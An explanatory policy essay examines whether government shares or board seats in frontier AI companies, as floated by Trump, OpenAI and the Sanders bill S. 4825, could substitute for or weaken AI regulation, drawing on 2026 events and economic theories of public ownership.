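# Could government shares or board seats in AI companies be used to argue against further regulation?

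## What does it mean for a government to own part of a company it regulates?

A government has a stake in a company when it owns shares or rights to acquire them. Governments hold stakes in airlines, banks, oil producers and carmakers, and often also write and enforce the rules those companies must obey. When a government is both owner and regulator, its stake gains value if the company prospers, but its regulators may have to do things that make the company less prosperous.

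The government's possible dual role as owner and regulator became a practical question for artificial intelligence in 2026, when President Donald Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each suggested public ownership of part of the leading AI companies. These are the frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The ideas differ widely. *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, covers both a Senate bill that would transfer half the equity of certain AI companies to a public fund and White House discussions whose details nobody had published by July.

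If a government owns part of an AI company or has a seat on its board, people can argue that it doesn't need to regulate the company further. This is the substitution argument, and its strength depends first on what exactly the government would own.

### What a share gives its holder

A share entitles its holder to part of any dividends and part of whatever remains for shareholders if the company is sold or closes. It usually also carries the right to vote on who becomes a director and on mergers and other fundamental changes. Shareholders also get some information, chiefly the annual accounts, and in many legal systems they have a limited right to inspect the company's records. These rights can be split up and sold separately, so two governments that each own 10% of a company may have very different powers over it.

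| Instrument | What the holder gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voting share | A claim on value and a say in decisions, normally one vote per share | The stock that the Sanders bill would transfer to a public fund |
| Non-voting share | A claim on value and no say | Alphabet's Class C shares, which trade on the stock exchange without votes |
| Warrant | A right to buy shares later at a price fixed now, with no vote until the holder buys | A right to buy 1 million shares at $20, worth $30 million to use if the price reaches $50 |
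| Golden share | A veto over named decisions, whatever fraction of the company the holder owns | Washington's golden share in US Steel |
| Board seat | A director's vote on strategy, budgets and the choice of chief executive, and access to board papers | A government representative on an AI company's board under the Sanders bill |
| Board observer | A place in the meeting and usually the papers, without a vote | Microsoft's place at OpenAI's board meetings for some months in 2023 and 2024 |

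Voting power is the most important part of a large stake. If each share carries one vote, a government with 10% of the shares loses whenever the other shareholders unite against it. With exactly 50%, it can block any decision that needs a majority, but it needs another shareholder's support to pass one. One more share normally lets it choose the board. Some technology companies have given their founders shares with extra votes, so half of the equity may not carry half of the votes. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Sanders bill, S. 4825, would attach voting rights and board representation to the equity it transfers.

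A board seat gives more access to information about a company than ordinary shares do. Directors can see spending plans and product decisions long before the public does. They also owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders, no matter who nominated them. A board observer sees much of the same information but generally has no vote and no fiduciary duty.

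The US government can also have a financial interest in a company without owning any of it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government's existing deals with private firms include loans and revenue sharing as well as equity. A revenue-sharing deal gives the government an owner's reason to want sales to grow, but no shareholder votes.

### How regulation differs

Regulation means binding rules that apply to every company doing the regulated activity, enforced by a public body with powers to inspect, prohibit and penalise. A company must follow these rules even if its shareholders object, whereas those shareholders can outvote a government that owns a minority stake. The rules also cover companies in which the government has no shares and companies founded after the rules are made. Because the regulator's powers come from statute, it can demand documents, stop a product or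 impose a fine whether or not the board agrees.

When a government owns part of a company it regulates, its powers as owner and regulator interfere with each other. Suppose it owns half of a company and fines it $1 billion. The treasury receives $1 billion, but the government's shares lose about $500 million in value, so private shareholders bear only half of the penalty. The larger the government's stake, the less of the fine private shareholders bear.

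Government ownership might also lead to more regulation, of a kind that protects the part-owned company. American Action Forum's *AI*, an essay from a free-market think tank that opposes public stakes, warns that companies would use the government's place on the board to press for rules that keep new competitors out. The essay bases this prediction on incentives and gives no example of it happening. Still, the possibility is a good reason not to measure a stake's effect by counting rules.

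### The oversight AI developers face in December 2026

In the United States, federal oversight of frontier models is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a scheme for the government to examine models before developers release them widely. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other "trusted partners". The scheme applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates with the help of a classified test of cyber abilities. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Officials finalised the scheme in August but had not published it by 10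 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed further commitments with the president, including independent audits and a board-level committee to review each company's internal controls. The White House announced no means of enforcing these commitments, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety but named no members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

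Congress has drafted several bills on frontier AI models but enacted none. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, followed in July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) said it could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier models. By September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). At the end of that month, Duball described Congress as at an impasse and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation. California and New York, however, have passed their own laws. California's Transparency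 in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties for violations. New York's frontier-model law is the RAISE Act. The federal government has begun to contest some state rules in court. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

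The European Union has the most complete set of powers. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal and fine the developer. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed many duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns against reading it as a general pause. In one respect, the amendment tightened supervision of frontier developers. When a company builds both a general-purpose model and a product on top of it, the AI Office alone now oversees the product, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. National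 authorities handle the exceptions, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

A federal stake would make only the federal government both an owner and a regulator. The European Commission and California would own nothing and could keep enforcing their rules, unless Congress overrode the state laws. The federal government has little binding regulation of frontier models for a stake to replace, so the argument that ownership can substitute for regulation would mostly serve as a reason not to pass the bills now in draft. Those bills would also displace state laws, so a weak federal statute could leave American developers with fewer binding duties than they have today.

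### The substitution argument, step by step

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. The public, through its government, owns part of the company or has a seat on its board.
2. Owners and directors can see what the company does and can steer it.
3. Separate rules would therefore add cost without adding protection.
4. So further regulation of the company is unnecessary.

Sanders made a version of the second step in a newspaper essay quoted by the American Action Forum. He argued that with voting shares and seats on each board, the government could "block decisions that hurt our citizens and push for policies that help them." This claim about what owners can do does not imply that rules would become redundant. Someone could firmly believe in the power of a government director and still want regulators to inspect the company.

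Whether a government can use its stake to get information about a company and influence its decisions depends on the kind of stake it holds. A warrant gives the public a chance to profit but no votes until the government exercises it. A non-voting share gives a claim on the company's value but no control over its decisions. A golden share that lets the government veto the sale of a factory would not let it block the release of a model that can break into computer networks. The argument against further regulation therefore depends on the stake carrying the right powers, which can't be judged from its size alone.

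The argument that a government doesn't need rules for a company it can steer as an owner also assumes that it would use its ownership powers for the same ends as a regulator would. An owner may prefer a higher share price, or accept risks that fall mostly on people outside the company. Even if the argument worked for one company, it would give no reason to leave a rival without a public owner unregulated. A defender could answer that the government should take a stake in all of them, which is roughly what the Sanders bill would do for the largest, but new companies would still enter the market without a public owner.

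### Three ways a stake can displace rules

A government stake can displace regulation if people openly argue that it makes regulation unnecessary, if a company trades it for lighter regulation, or if regulation gradually weakens after the government becomes an owner. Each leaves different evidence, and evidence of one may be of little use in detecting the others.

In an open claim, a minister, legislator or company makes the substitution argument explicitly, saying that a government stake makes some rule unnecessary. The evidence would be a speech, lobbying paper, testimony or court filing that connects the two, not just signs that the same person likes stakes and dislikes rules. Trump has discussed public stakes with AI companies and opposes federal legislation, but in the remarks that Duball reports from 29 September, he based the case for a light touch on the developers' "tremendous self-policing"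 and on how hard it is for outsiders to get into complex models. Both reasons would apply just as well if the government owned no shares. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the same day the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump has also used the word "partnerships" for possible stakes, according to the American Action Forum. Someone could easily connect these two kinds of partnership, but the remarks don't count as an open claim unless someone does.

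In a bargain, the company gives up equity in exchange for lighter regulation, and nobody has to argue that government ownership protects the public. The clearest proof would be a contract or statute that combines a transfer of shares with a concession, such as an exemption, an override of state laws or a promise of quick approval. The next best evidence would be records from the negotiations, or a concession that came soon after the deal and that comparable companies did not get. Timing alone is weak evidence, since a government that is active in an industry tends to take several actions at once. There is precedent for exchanging a stake for an official decision. The American Action Forum recounts that the government obtained its golden share in US Steel while approving the company's merger with Nippon Steel. That was a conditional merger approval, and it does not by itself show that anyone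 relaxed a safety rule.

Enforcement can weaken gradually without any statement or deal. The rules remain in force, but inspectors come less often, cases take longer, or fines shrink, perhaps because officials know that their own government will bear part of the loss. Researchers can detect this only by comparing how regulators treat companies with a state owner and similar companies without one, ideally both before and after the state bought in. The comparison is easy to get wrong because governments tend to buy stakes in companies that are in trouble or that they consider strategic, and regulators might be more lenient or stricter with such companies regardless of who owned them.

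The comparison would be harder still for frontier AI in the United States. The test that decides which models count as "covered" is classified, and the review is voluntary, so there are no public penalties and few inspections to compare. If a part-owned developer's models were no longer being labeled "covered", people outside the government would be unlikely to notice.

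## What public stakes in AI companies have been proposed, and would they replace regulation?

The proposals for public ownership of AI companies started from a worry that if AI takes over much of the work people now do for a living, income will shift to whoever owns the AI. A public stake would return some of that income to everyone else. OpenAI and Trump have mostly discussed the control of dangerous models separately from ownership. Sanders has linked the two by proposing that the government use its shares to slow AI down.

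### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper of policy ideas for an economy with superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest humans. Its proposals included a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people who own no shares today, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". The fund could buy shares in AI companies and in the many other firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* reprints the proposal. OpenAI did not specify where the fund would get its money, but suggested that policymakers and AI companies settle this together. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's web page introducing the paper, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

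Such a fund would have little influence over any one developer because it would invest across the economy. Gardels also cites a more specific scheme that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed elsewhere. Companies above a certain valuation would pay a yearly tax in shares worth 2.5% of their market value. If a company issued new shares to pay the tax and the fund never sold any, the fund would own about 5% of the company after two years, 22% after ten and just over half after 28. If the shares carried votes, the government would gradually become the controlling shareholder without Congress ever deciding that it should.

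OpenAI asked for regulation in the same paper. In Gardels's extracts, the company wants governments to adopt "common-sense AI regulation" that protects children and reduces national security risks without entrenching leading firms. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, notes more specific requests for audits, incident reporting and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's institute for AI testing and standards. A critical essay in Tech Policy Press quotes OpenAI as writing that certain models may need "stronger controls". OpenAI proposes the fund to spread wealth and the rules to reduce risk, and it doesn't offer either as a reason to do without the other in these passages.

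Several critics doubted that OpenAI meant what it wrote about rules. Salvaggio compared the paper with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required third-party audits, incident reports and safety protocols before deployment. OpenAI opposed the bill and, after the legislature passed it, lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected to the bill's details, or to a state regulating frontier AI, rather than to its aims.

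Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI was more positive. He told Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a ‘New Deal’*, that the paper improved on OpenAI's earlier documents and made good suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. But he also pointed to Leading the Future, a political action committee whose biggest donor has been OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee has worked against the congressional candidate Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

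Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, was harsher. Goldman quotes him calling the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He argued that its ideas amount to fundamental changes in society, which need heavy political work and won't happen by themselves. If he is right, proposing a wealth fund could hinder regulation even before the government owns any shares, by drawing politicians' attention away from smaller measures such as audit requirements. But Leicht was criticizing the paper as a whole, and the remarks Goldman quotes do not single out the fund.

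Crews (2026), a libertarian critic, fears the reverse. *Welcome to the Machine*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, lists the wealth fund among many ways in which OpenAI would entangle business with government. Crews expects public money, partnerships and "tight regulation" to grow together and favour a handful of dominant firms. OpenAI's paper is too vague to rule out either outcome.

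### The 5% stake

On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company and had proposed that other American AI companies give similar stakes (Reuters account in BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). The newspaper cited two people familiar with the talks. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and it was unclear whether the other companies would agree. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) attributes the idea to Altman and names US sovereign funds as the recipients. The talks were at an early stage, according to *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026).

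A stake of that size would give the government money but very little control, because the other shareholders could outvote it. The details of the White House discussions were still unpublished in July, so it was unclear whether the shares would come with a board seat or access to information.

The offer came when relations between the administration and the developers were tense. In June Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order to keep them from foreign nationals. Days later OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. The government lifted the curbs on Anthropic on 30 June, two days before the Financial Times story. Both companies were also planning to go public, and investors dislike uncertainty about what a regulator will do next. Reuters suggested in the BNN Bloomberg report that a stake could help OpenAI "sweeten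 ties" with an administration increasingly involved in regulating AI.

Trading a small stake for lighter rules could make commercial sense for an AI developer. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and its owners expect a punitive law to reduce that by 10%. Giving the government 5% of the company would cost them $50 billion, while the law would cost them $100 billion. On average, they would gain from the trade if the gift had a better than even chance of preventing the law. They would not have to persuade anyone that the stake protects the public, as long as the government wanted the shares more than the law.

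The arithmetic shows only that OpenAI had a motive for the offer. OpenAI also had another reason to make it. The public was turning against AI over layoffs and other economic upheaval, and a national shareholding might reduce that opposition. Altman has also long argued for sharing AI's gains through ownership, for example by proposing a tax payable in shares.

Two months later OpenAI asked Congress for binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments". He called on Congress to pass mandatory national requirements on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting before it adjourned. He wrote that states should keep legislating until Congress acts, and endorsed four California bills, including one on AI auditors and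 one on screening orders for synthetic genes. OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of these bills, but changed its position after the recent jump in its models' capabilities.

Lehane also argued that standards the industry writes for itself would "complement—not replace—mandatory federal safeguards and democratic oversight". His essay does not mention a public stake, but a company that planned to use public ownership to argue against legislation would have little reason to tell Congress that voluntary measures are inadequate and ask for a statute.

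A company can sincerely support regulation in general and still offer something of value to get a milder statute. Lehane wants federal rules to be "strong but carefully targeted" and to apply only to the few laboratories at the frontier. thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* describes an OpenAI proposal to build those rules on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, with a strengthened CAISI to enforce them. Much would remain to negotiate, including the size of penalties and whether the government could block a release.

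### Trump's "partnership with the American public"

Trump raised the idea of government stakes on 5 June, three days after he signed the order that set up voluntary pre-release review. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as candidates, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI And xAI* (2026). According to Columbia Gorge News, he described a possible stake as "a partnership with the American public" and said officials would consider the idea. Later that month he said stakes would make the American people rich, as quoted in Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026). He also suggested that people would like AI better if they shared in its success.

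None of these reasons concerns the safety of models. Trump did not say that a government shareholder would inspect or restrain AI companies, or that it would do so better than a regulator. His point about popularity could still matter for regulation, because some of the pressure for new AI laws comes from people who expect to lose out from AI. If a yearly payment made them feel better about the technology, which is a guess, politicians would hear fewer demands for rules. That would be a fourth way for a stake to displace regulation, through voters rather than through an argument, a deal or a change in enforcement.

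In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to draw up a plan for a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds investments for public benefit, but Columbia Gorge News reported in June 2026 that the government had not yet established one. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026) at the end of July, it was still unclear who would choose the companies, where the money would come from, how the government would earn income from its holdings and what would happen if share prices fell. Free shares of the kind OpenAI reportedly offered would settle only the question of where the money would come from. The commentary also points out that owning part of the AI companies would not by itself make them pay for the disruption they cause to workers. That would require a separate decision, as would safety.

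### How the Sanders bill would create a public stake

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, S. 4825, in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. It is by far the most detailed of the proposals. Formally, it is a tax that companies would pay in shares. Each company would have to issue enough new shares for the government to own 50% of the total afterwards.

If a company with 100 shares gave the government 50 new ones, the government would own 50 out of 150, or a third. For the government to own half, the company would have to issue 100 new shares, making 200 in all. An investor with 10 shares would still have 10, but they would be 5% of the company instead of 10%. No cash would leave the company, and it would own the same computers and models. If it was worth $100 billion, each share would fall from $1 billion to $500 million, and the private shareholders as a group would lose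 $50 billion.

Sanders describes this as a one-time tax in his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The main transfer would happen once, but the bill also taxes every later issue of shares, including shares a company gives its staff. If the company in the example later sold 50 shares to new investors, it would have to issue another 50 to the fund.

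| Stage | Private shares | Public fund's shares | Total | Fund's portion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| After the tax | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| After selling 50 shares to new investors | 150 | 150 | 300 | 50% |

The new investors would own 50 of 300 shares, or about 17%. Without the matching issue, they would have owned 50 of 250, or 20%. They would presumably pay less for the smaller stake, so selling shares would become a more expensive way for AI companies to raise money.

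The company must also give the fund each class of share in proportion, which matters where founders hold shares with extra votes. Suppose that 20 of the original 100 shares carry ten votes each and the other 80 carry one, which makes 280 votes. The fund would receive another 20 ten-vote shares and 80 one-vote shares, which also carry 280 votes. Founders could not use their special shares to keep the fund in the minority, because it would have half of the votes as well as half of the value, though it would still be one vote short of a majority.

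The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing hardware for AI, advanced robotics, or models whose training used at least 10²⁵ operations. It would therefore cover many companies that train no models, such as chipmakers, but not a laboratory that had trained a very capable model and sold almost nothing. A revenue threshold suits a bill about sharing wealth, because a company with few sales has not yet produced much to share. It suits safety less well, since a model can be dangerous before it earns any money.

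### Who would control the shares, and for what purpose

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would nominate four members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders's office calls the lists bipartisan. The bill requires the two leaders to consult the senior members of both parties on a committee when they draw up the lists for five of the seats. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

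One seat goes to a person with experience in AI. A summary of the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes this member as representing AI safety expertise, but the legal text allows anyone with experience in the "development, deployment, or governance" of AI systems. Someone who had spent a career selling AI products could fill the seat after two years away from any company the bill covers.

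The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would place as many directors on each company's board as its shares allow, and those directors would have to pursue the same goals. Their fiduciary duty would normally limit how far they could go, but the U.S. Senate bill makes these goals a proper purpose for the fund's directors even where they conflict with the company's financial interests. It also protects the directors from lawsuits for pursuing them.

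A government director under S. 4825 could therefore vote to hold back a profitable model because it was unsafe, and no shareholder could sue on that ground. No other feature of the bill brings a director as close to being a regulator. Unlike the Sanders plan, a 5% gift of shares would not by itself change anyone's duties. But the bill does not rank the five goals, so a director who thought a release would help workers or keep the company solvent could vote for it with the same legal protection, whatever the risk to the public.

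The public would learn more about the fund's votes as a shareholder than about what its directors did. The commission would have to publish every shareholder vote at least quarterly. It would also have to report each year on the positions taken by any "commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company, but the bill elsewhere forbids commissioners to sit on those boards. The fund's designated representatives would sit there instead, and the reporting duty does not mention them. This looks like a drafting mistake, and Congress could easily correct it. If it doesn't, the public will be unable to check whether the fund's directors have ever voted against a risky release.

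### Would the bill let the public slow AI down?

Sanders presents the fund's votes as a way for the public to slow AI down. "The American people must have the ability to slow it down," he said in a statement from his Senate office, adding that the legislation would give them that ability. The $7 trillion fund in the title of his press release would be large enough to do this, if size gives it control.

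The bill also bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct, or has that effect. Suppose the commission wanted all the leading developers to wait six months before training a larger model. If its directors pressed for the delay at every company, a rival or an investor could argue that the government was coordinating competitors. If they pressed for it at only one company, the others would move ahead. A statute could impose the same delay on every developer without raising this problem. A court might decide that a pause for safety is not "competitive conduct", but the bill does not define the term.

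The American Action Forum criticises the same clause for being too weak. It argues that the law would give all the fund's directors the same five goals, so they would tend to vote alike, which would produce coordination without anyone planning it. It notes that antitrust law, in Section 8 of the Clayton Act, already prohibits one person from serving as a director of two competing firms, and says it is unclear how anyone would enforce the new ban. The two criticisms support each other to some extent, because a commission probably could not slow the industry as a whole without breaking the clause.

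Payments to the public could also make the commission reluctant to impose a slowdown. The fund would pay out about 5% of its value each year. If it were worth $7 trillion, that would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for every American. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to make these payments. If it sold none, AI companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends, because the fund would receive only half. Sanders's office argues that if the companies lose value, they will bear the losses and the government will not. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the yearly payment would shrink if the fund lost value, so people who had come to rely on it would have a reason to oppose a slowdown.

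### What S. 4825 does to other regulation

S. 4825 contains no limit on other regulation. It would not override state AI laws, exempt part-owned companies from any statute, or tell an agency to defer to the commission. It also lacks a savings clause, a provision stating that other legal duties and powers remain untouched, which laws that create a new power often include. When a law is silent on these points, existing law normally stays in force, so California could keep enforcing its rules and Congress could pass new ones.

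The silence would still leave room for argument. A company resisting a state safety rule could tell a court that Congress had already given a federal commission the task of promoting public safety at AI companies. It might also cite the clause that protects a board's action from being challenged for advancing the bill's goals. But that clause seems aimed at shareholder lawsuits, and a state that fined a company for breaking a testing rule would not be objecting to the board's goals. Both arguments look weak, and one sentence in the bill would be enough to rule them out.

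S. 4825 would itself add regulation. The Federal Trade Commission would have to make every covered company separate its AI business from its other businesses within 90 days. A company such as Google could not keep its AI operations and its advertising business under one owner. The separated AI company could not lend to businesses outside AI, share directors with them or enter joint ventures with them. An agency would enforce these rules on all covered companies without having to win a shareholder vote. Sanders evidently does not think that owning half the shares would achieve everything he wants. But the bill has no rules on model safety. It does not require companies to test models or report incidents, and it creates no power to stop a release. For those matters, it relies entirely on what the commission and its directors could achieve from inside the companies.

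### Anthropic, and stakes outside the United States

Anthropic has published the idea of a public stake as one of several policy options for AI's effects on the economy. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* summary quotes its suggestion of "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI". In the findings at the start of the U.S. Senate bill, Sanders quotes Anthropic's view that a fund could "shape the sector's behavior" as well as distribute wealth more equitably. OpenAI's description of its own fund covers only income. Anthropic goes further by saying that an owner can influence what AI companies do, which is the second step of the substitution argument, but it does not say in these remarks that such influence would make rules unnecessary.

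Sanders uses these quotations to claim that industry leaders support a fund so that Americans have "a seat at the table". The quotations support this less strongly than he suggests. OpenAI proposed a way to share returns. Elon Musk, whom the bill also cites, proposed cheques from the federal government, which would involve no shares. Only Anthropic's statement concerns how companies behave.

Proposing a fund is also different from offering shares to one. Two days after Trump named Anthropic as a candidate for a government stake, Tech Times reported that the company was "sitting it out". By contrast, Zuckerman suggests in the Prospect magazine essay *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that both Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking "insurance against regulation", as well as against Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. If Anthropic did stay out of the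 talks, Zuckerman's suggestion fits OpenAI better.

Other governments have pursued ownership on a smaller scale. Britain has a sovereign AI fund, and India has reportedly arranged a stake in Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up that builds models for Indian languages. Both are attempts to develop a national industry and have little bearing on whether Washington would regulate frontier AI companies less strictly after buying stakes in them.

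### Has anyone said that a stake makes rules unnecessary?

In the statements described above, OpenAI, Trump, Sanders and Anthropic do not openly claim that public stakes would replace regulation. OpenAI asked for audits in the same paper in which it proposed a wealth fund, and for mandatory federal rules two months after the reported offer of shares. Trump's case against federal legislation in September did not rest on public ownership. Sanders comes nearest, because he says that voting shares would give the public control over the pace of AI. But he wants that control to restrain the companies, and he has not suggested that it should replace other restraints. If S. 4825 became law, a lobbyist opposed to regulation could still quote Sanders, its sponsor, as saying that the public now had the ability to slow AI down, and ask why Congress needed to do more.

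The idea of a bargain comes from observers. Reuters suggested that the companies might want better relations with an administration that regulates AI, and Zuckerman suggested that they might want insurance against regulation. Both are interpretations, and at the start of July the talks had produced no published terms that could confirm them. A 5% stake is more likely to be part of a bargain than the half of the shares that the Sanders bill would take. It gives the government too little power for anyone to claim convincingly that it could supervise a company as an owner, but it is small enough for a company to offer in exchange for something else. Half of the shares would be far too much to give up for most regulatory favours, and the Sanders bill would give the companies nothing in return.

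The accounts from June and July describe remarks, a bill and early talks, but no transfer of shares, so nobody could yet have observed the stake under discussion weakening enforcement. Critics have described how it could. Salvaggio argues that a public wealth fund would in effect enrol every citizen in a mutual fund for generative AI and tie social programmes to the industry's success. Under the Sanders bill, each person would receive about $1,000 a year, and a regulator who delayed a major release might reduce that payment.

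## What is the best case that ownership can do the work of regulation?

Economists have come closer to arguing that ownership would make rules unnecessary than the politicians and companies proposing public stakes, who have not made that argument. Since the 1980s, economists have compared public ownership with the regulation of private companies, and in some of their models a public owner protects people better than any rule could.

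The argument starts from two difficulties that every regulator faces. A company knows more about its own costs and risks than an outsider does, and nobody can write a rule for every case in advance. If the law required an AI developer to test whether its models help people make biological weapons, the developer could run those tests and still dismiss the staff who look for dangers that legislators never thought of.

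Rules for AI have had gaps of this kind. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in 2023 and Trump revoked in January 2025, made developers of the largest models report the results of their safety tests. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that the order did not specify which tests to run or which abilities to report. The companies' own policies also differed. OpenAI's called for new tests each time the effective computing power behind its models doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold.

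Developers also have a motive to exploit gaps in the rules. According to *From Principles to Rules* (2024), market incentives will probably lead them to spend too little on safety, because much of the harm would fall on other people and might exceed what a developer could pay in compensation. An owner who controls the company doesn't need a rule for every case, because it can give managers direct instructions, such as to keep the safety staff.

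### When ownership makes no difference

In 1987 the economists David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz described an ideal arrangement under which a private company would serve the public as well as a state-owned one. *Incomplete Contracts and Privatization* (Schmidt, 1995) explains how it works. The government auctions the right to run the company, together with a contract that pays the winner exactly what its output is worth to society. Suppose an AI model would bring the public $5 billion in benefits and $2 billion in harm, so the contract pays $3 billion. A developer that could prevent the harm for $500 million would do so without an inspector requiring it, because its payment would rise to $5 billion. If the auction were competitive, the winner would also pay the government nearly all of its expected profit.

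A state-owned company could do just as well in this ideal world. Schmidt takes this half of the argument from the economist Oliver Williamson. A government can run its company exactly as a private owner would, and intervene only where it can do better, for example to prevent pollution. Together, the two arguments imply that a government can achieve the same things by owning a company as by contracting with a private one.

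So ownership and regulation could, in principle, each do everything the other does, which leaves no reason to prefer a stake. The result depends on the government and the company being able to make unlimited payments to each other, and on a contract that covers every future event. For a frontier AI developer, someone would have to decide now what every model it might train over the next decade will be worth to society, counting any harm. Any advantage of ownership must therefore come from situations that contracts and rules don't cover.

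### What an owner can see

Ownership can give a government more information about a company than regulation would. Shapiro and Willig assumed this in *Economic Rationales for the Scope of Privatization* (1990), as did Schmidt, who gives the example of British Telecom. The British government presumably found it harder to get detailed information about the company after privatisation. An owner controls the accounting system, and can change how expensive the business looks by choosing the prices at which one part of the company charges another, or the method of writing off equipment. An outsider can't get all of this information by contract, because the owner still decides how to present the figures.

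An AI developer has similar discretion over which computing it counts as safety research and which worrying test results it investigates further. A controlling public owner could inspect the logs itself, which gives some support to the claim that owners can see what a company does.

Laffont (1994), in *Comment on "Public versus Regulated Private Enterprise," by Willig*, doubted that ownership reliably gives the government better information. The French finance ministry claimed that it knew less about certain companies after the state nationalised them. They had previously had to give the ministry information to justify their subsidies, but after nationalisation their directors had the political connections to bypass it and go straight to the president. An AI company with friends in the White House could bypass the agency that holds the government's shares in the same way. Laffont also pointed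 out that a public company still has a manager, who sees the information first and may have different aims from the minister.

Schmidt says that Shapiro and Willig saw ignorance as a safeguard, since an official who knows less about a company finds it harder to use the company for private ends. Their model therefore supports public ownership only where the officials in charge are fairly trustworthy.

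### Quality that no contract describes

The most useful model for the substitution argument deals with quality. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny 1997) examines when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a private contractor. Its main example is prisons, but it notes that any regulatory policy can be treated as an incomplete contract. In the model, a contract describes a basic service but leaves many details open, and the owner of the facility decides those details.

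The manager can put effort into two kinds of ideas, neither of which breaks the contract. One kind, such as hiring cheaper guards, cuts costs but also lowers quality. The other improves quality.

A private owner can cut costs without anyone's approval. The owner keeps all of the savings and ignores the lost quality, so costs fall too far. But to profit from a quality improvement, the owner must persuade the government to pay extra for it. Under the model's assumption that the two split the gain equally, the owner puts too little effort into improving quality.

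A public manager needs the government's approval to carry out ideas for cutting costs or improving quality. The government considers the lost quality before it approves a cost cut, which removes the private owner's worst temptation, to save money at the expense of quality. But the manager receives at most half of the gain from any good idea, and usually less, because the government can replace the manager and keep part of the idea. The manager therefore does too little to cut costs or improve quality. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* accepts that these incentives are weak but traces them to the government's willingness to cover a public manager's losses.

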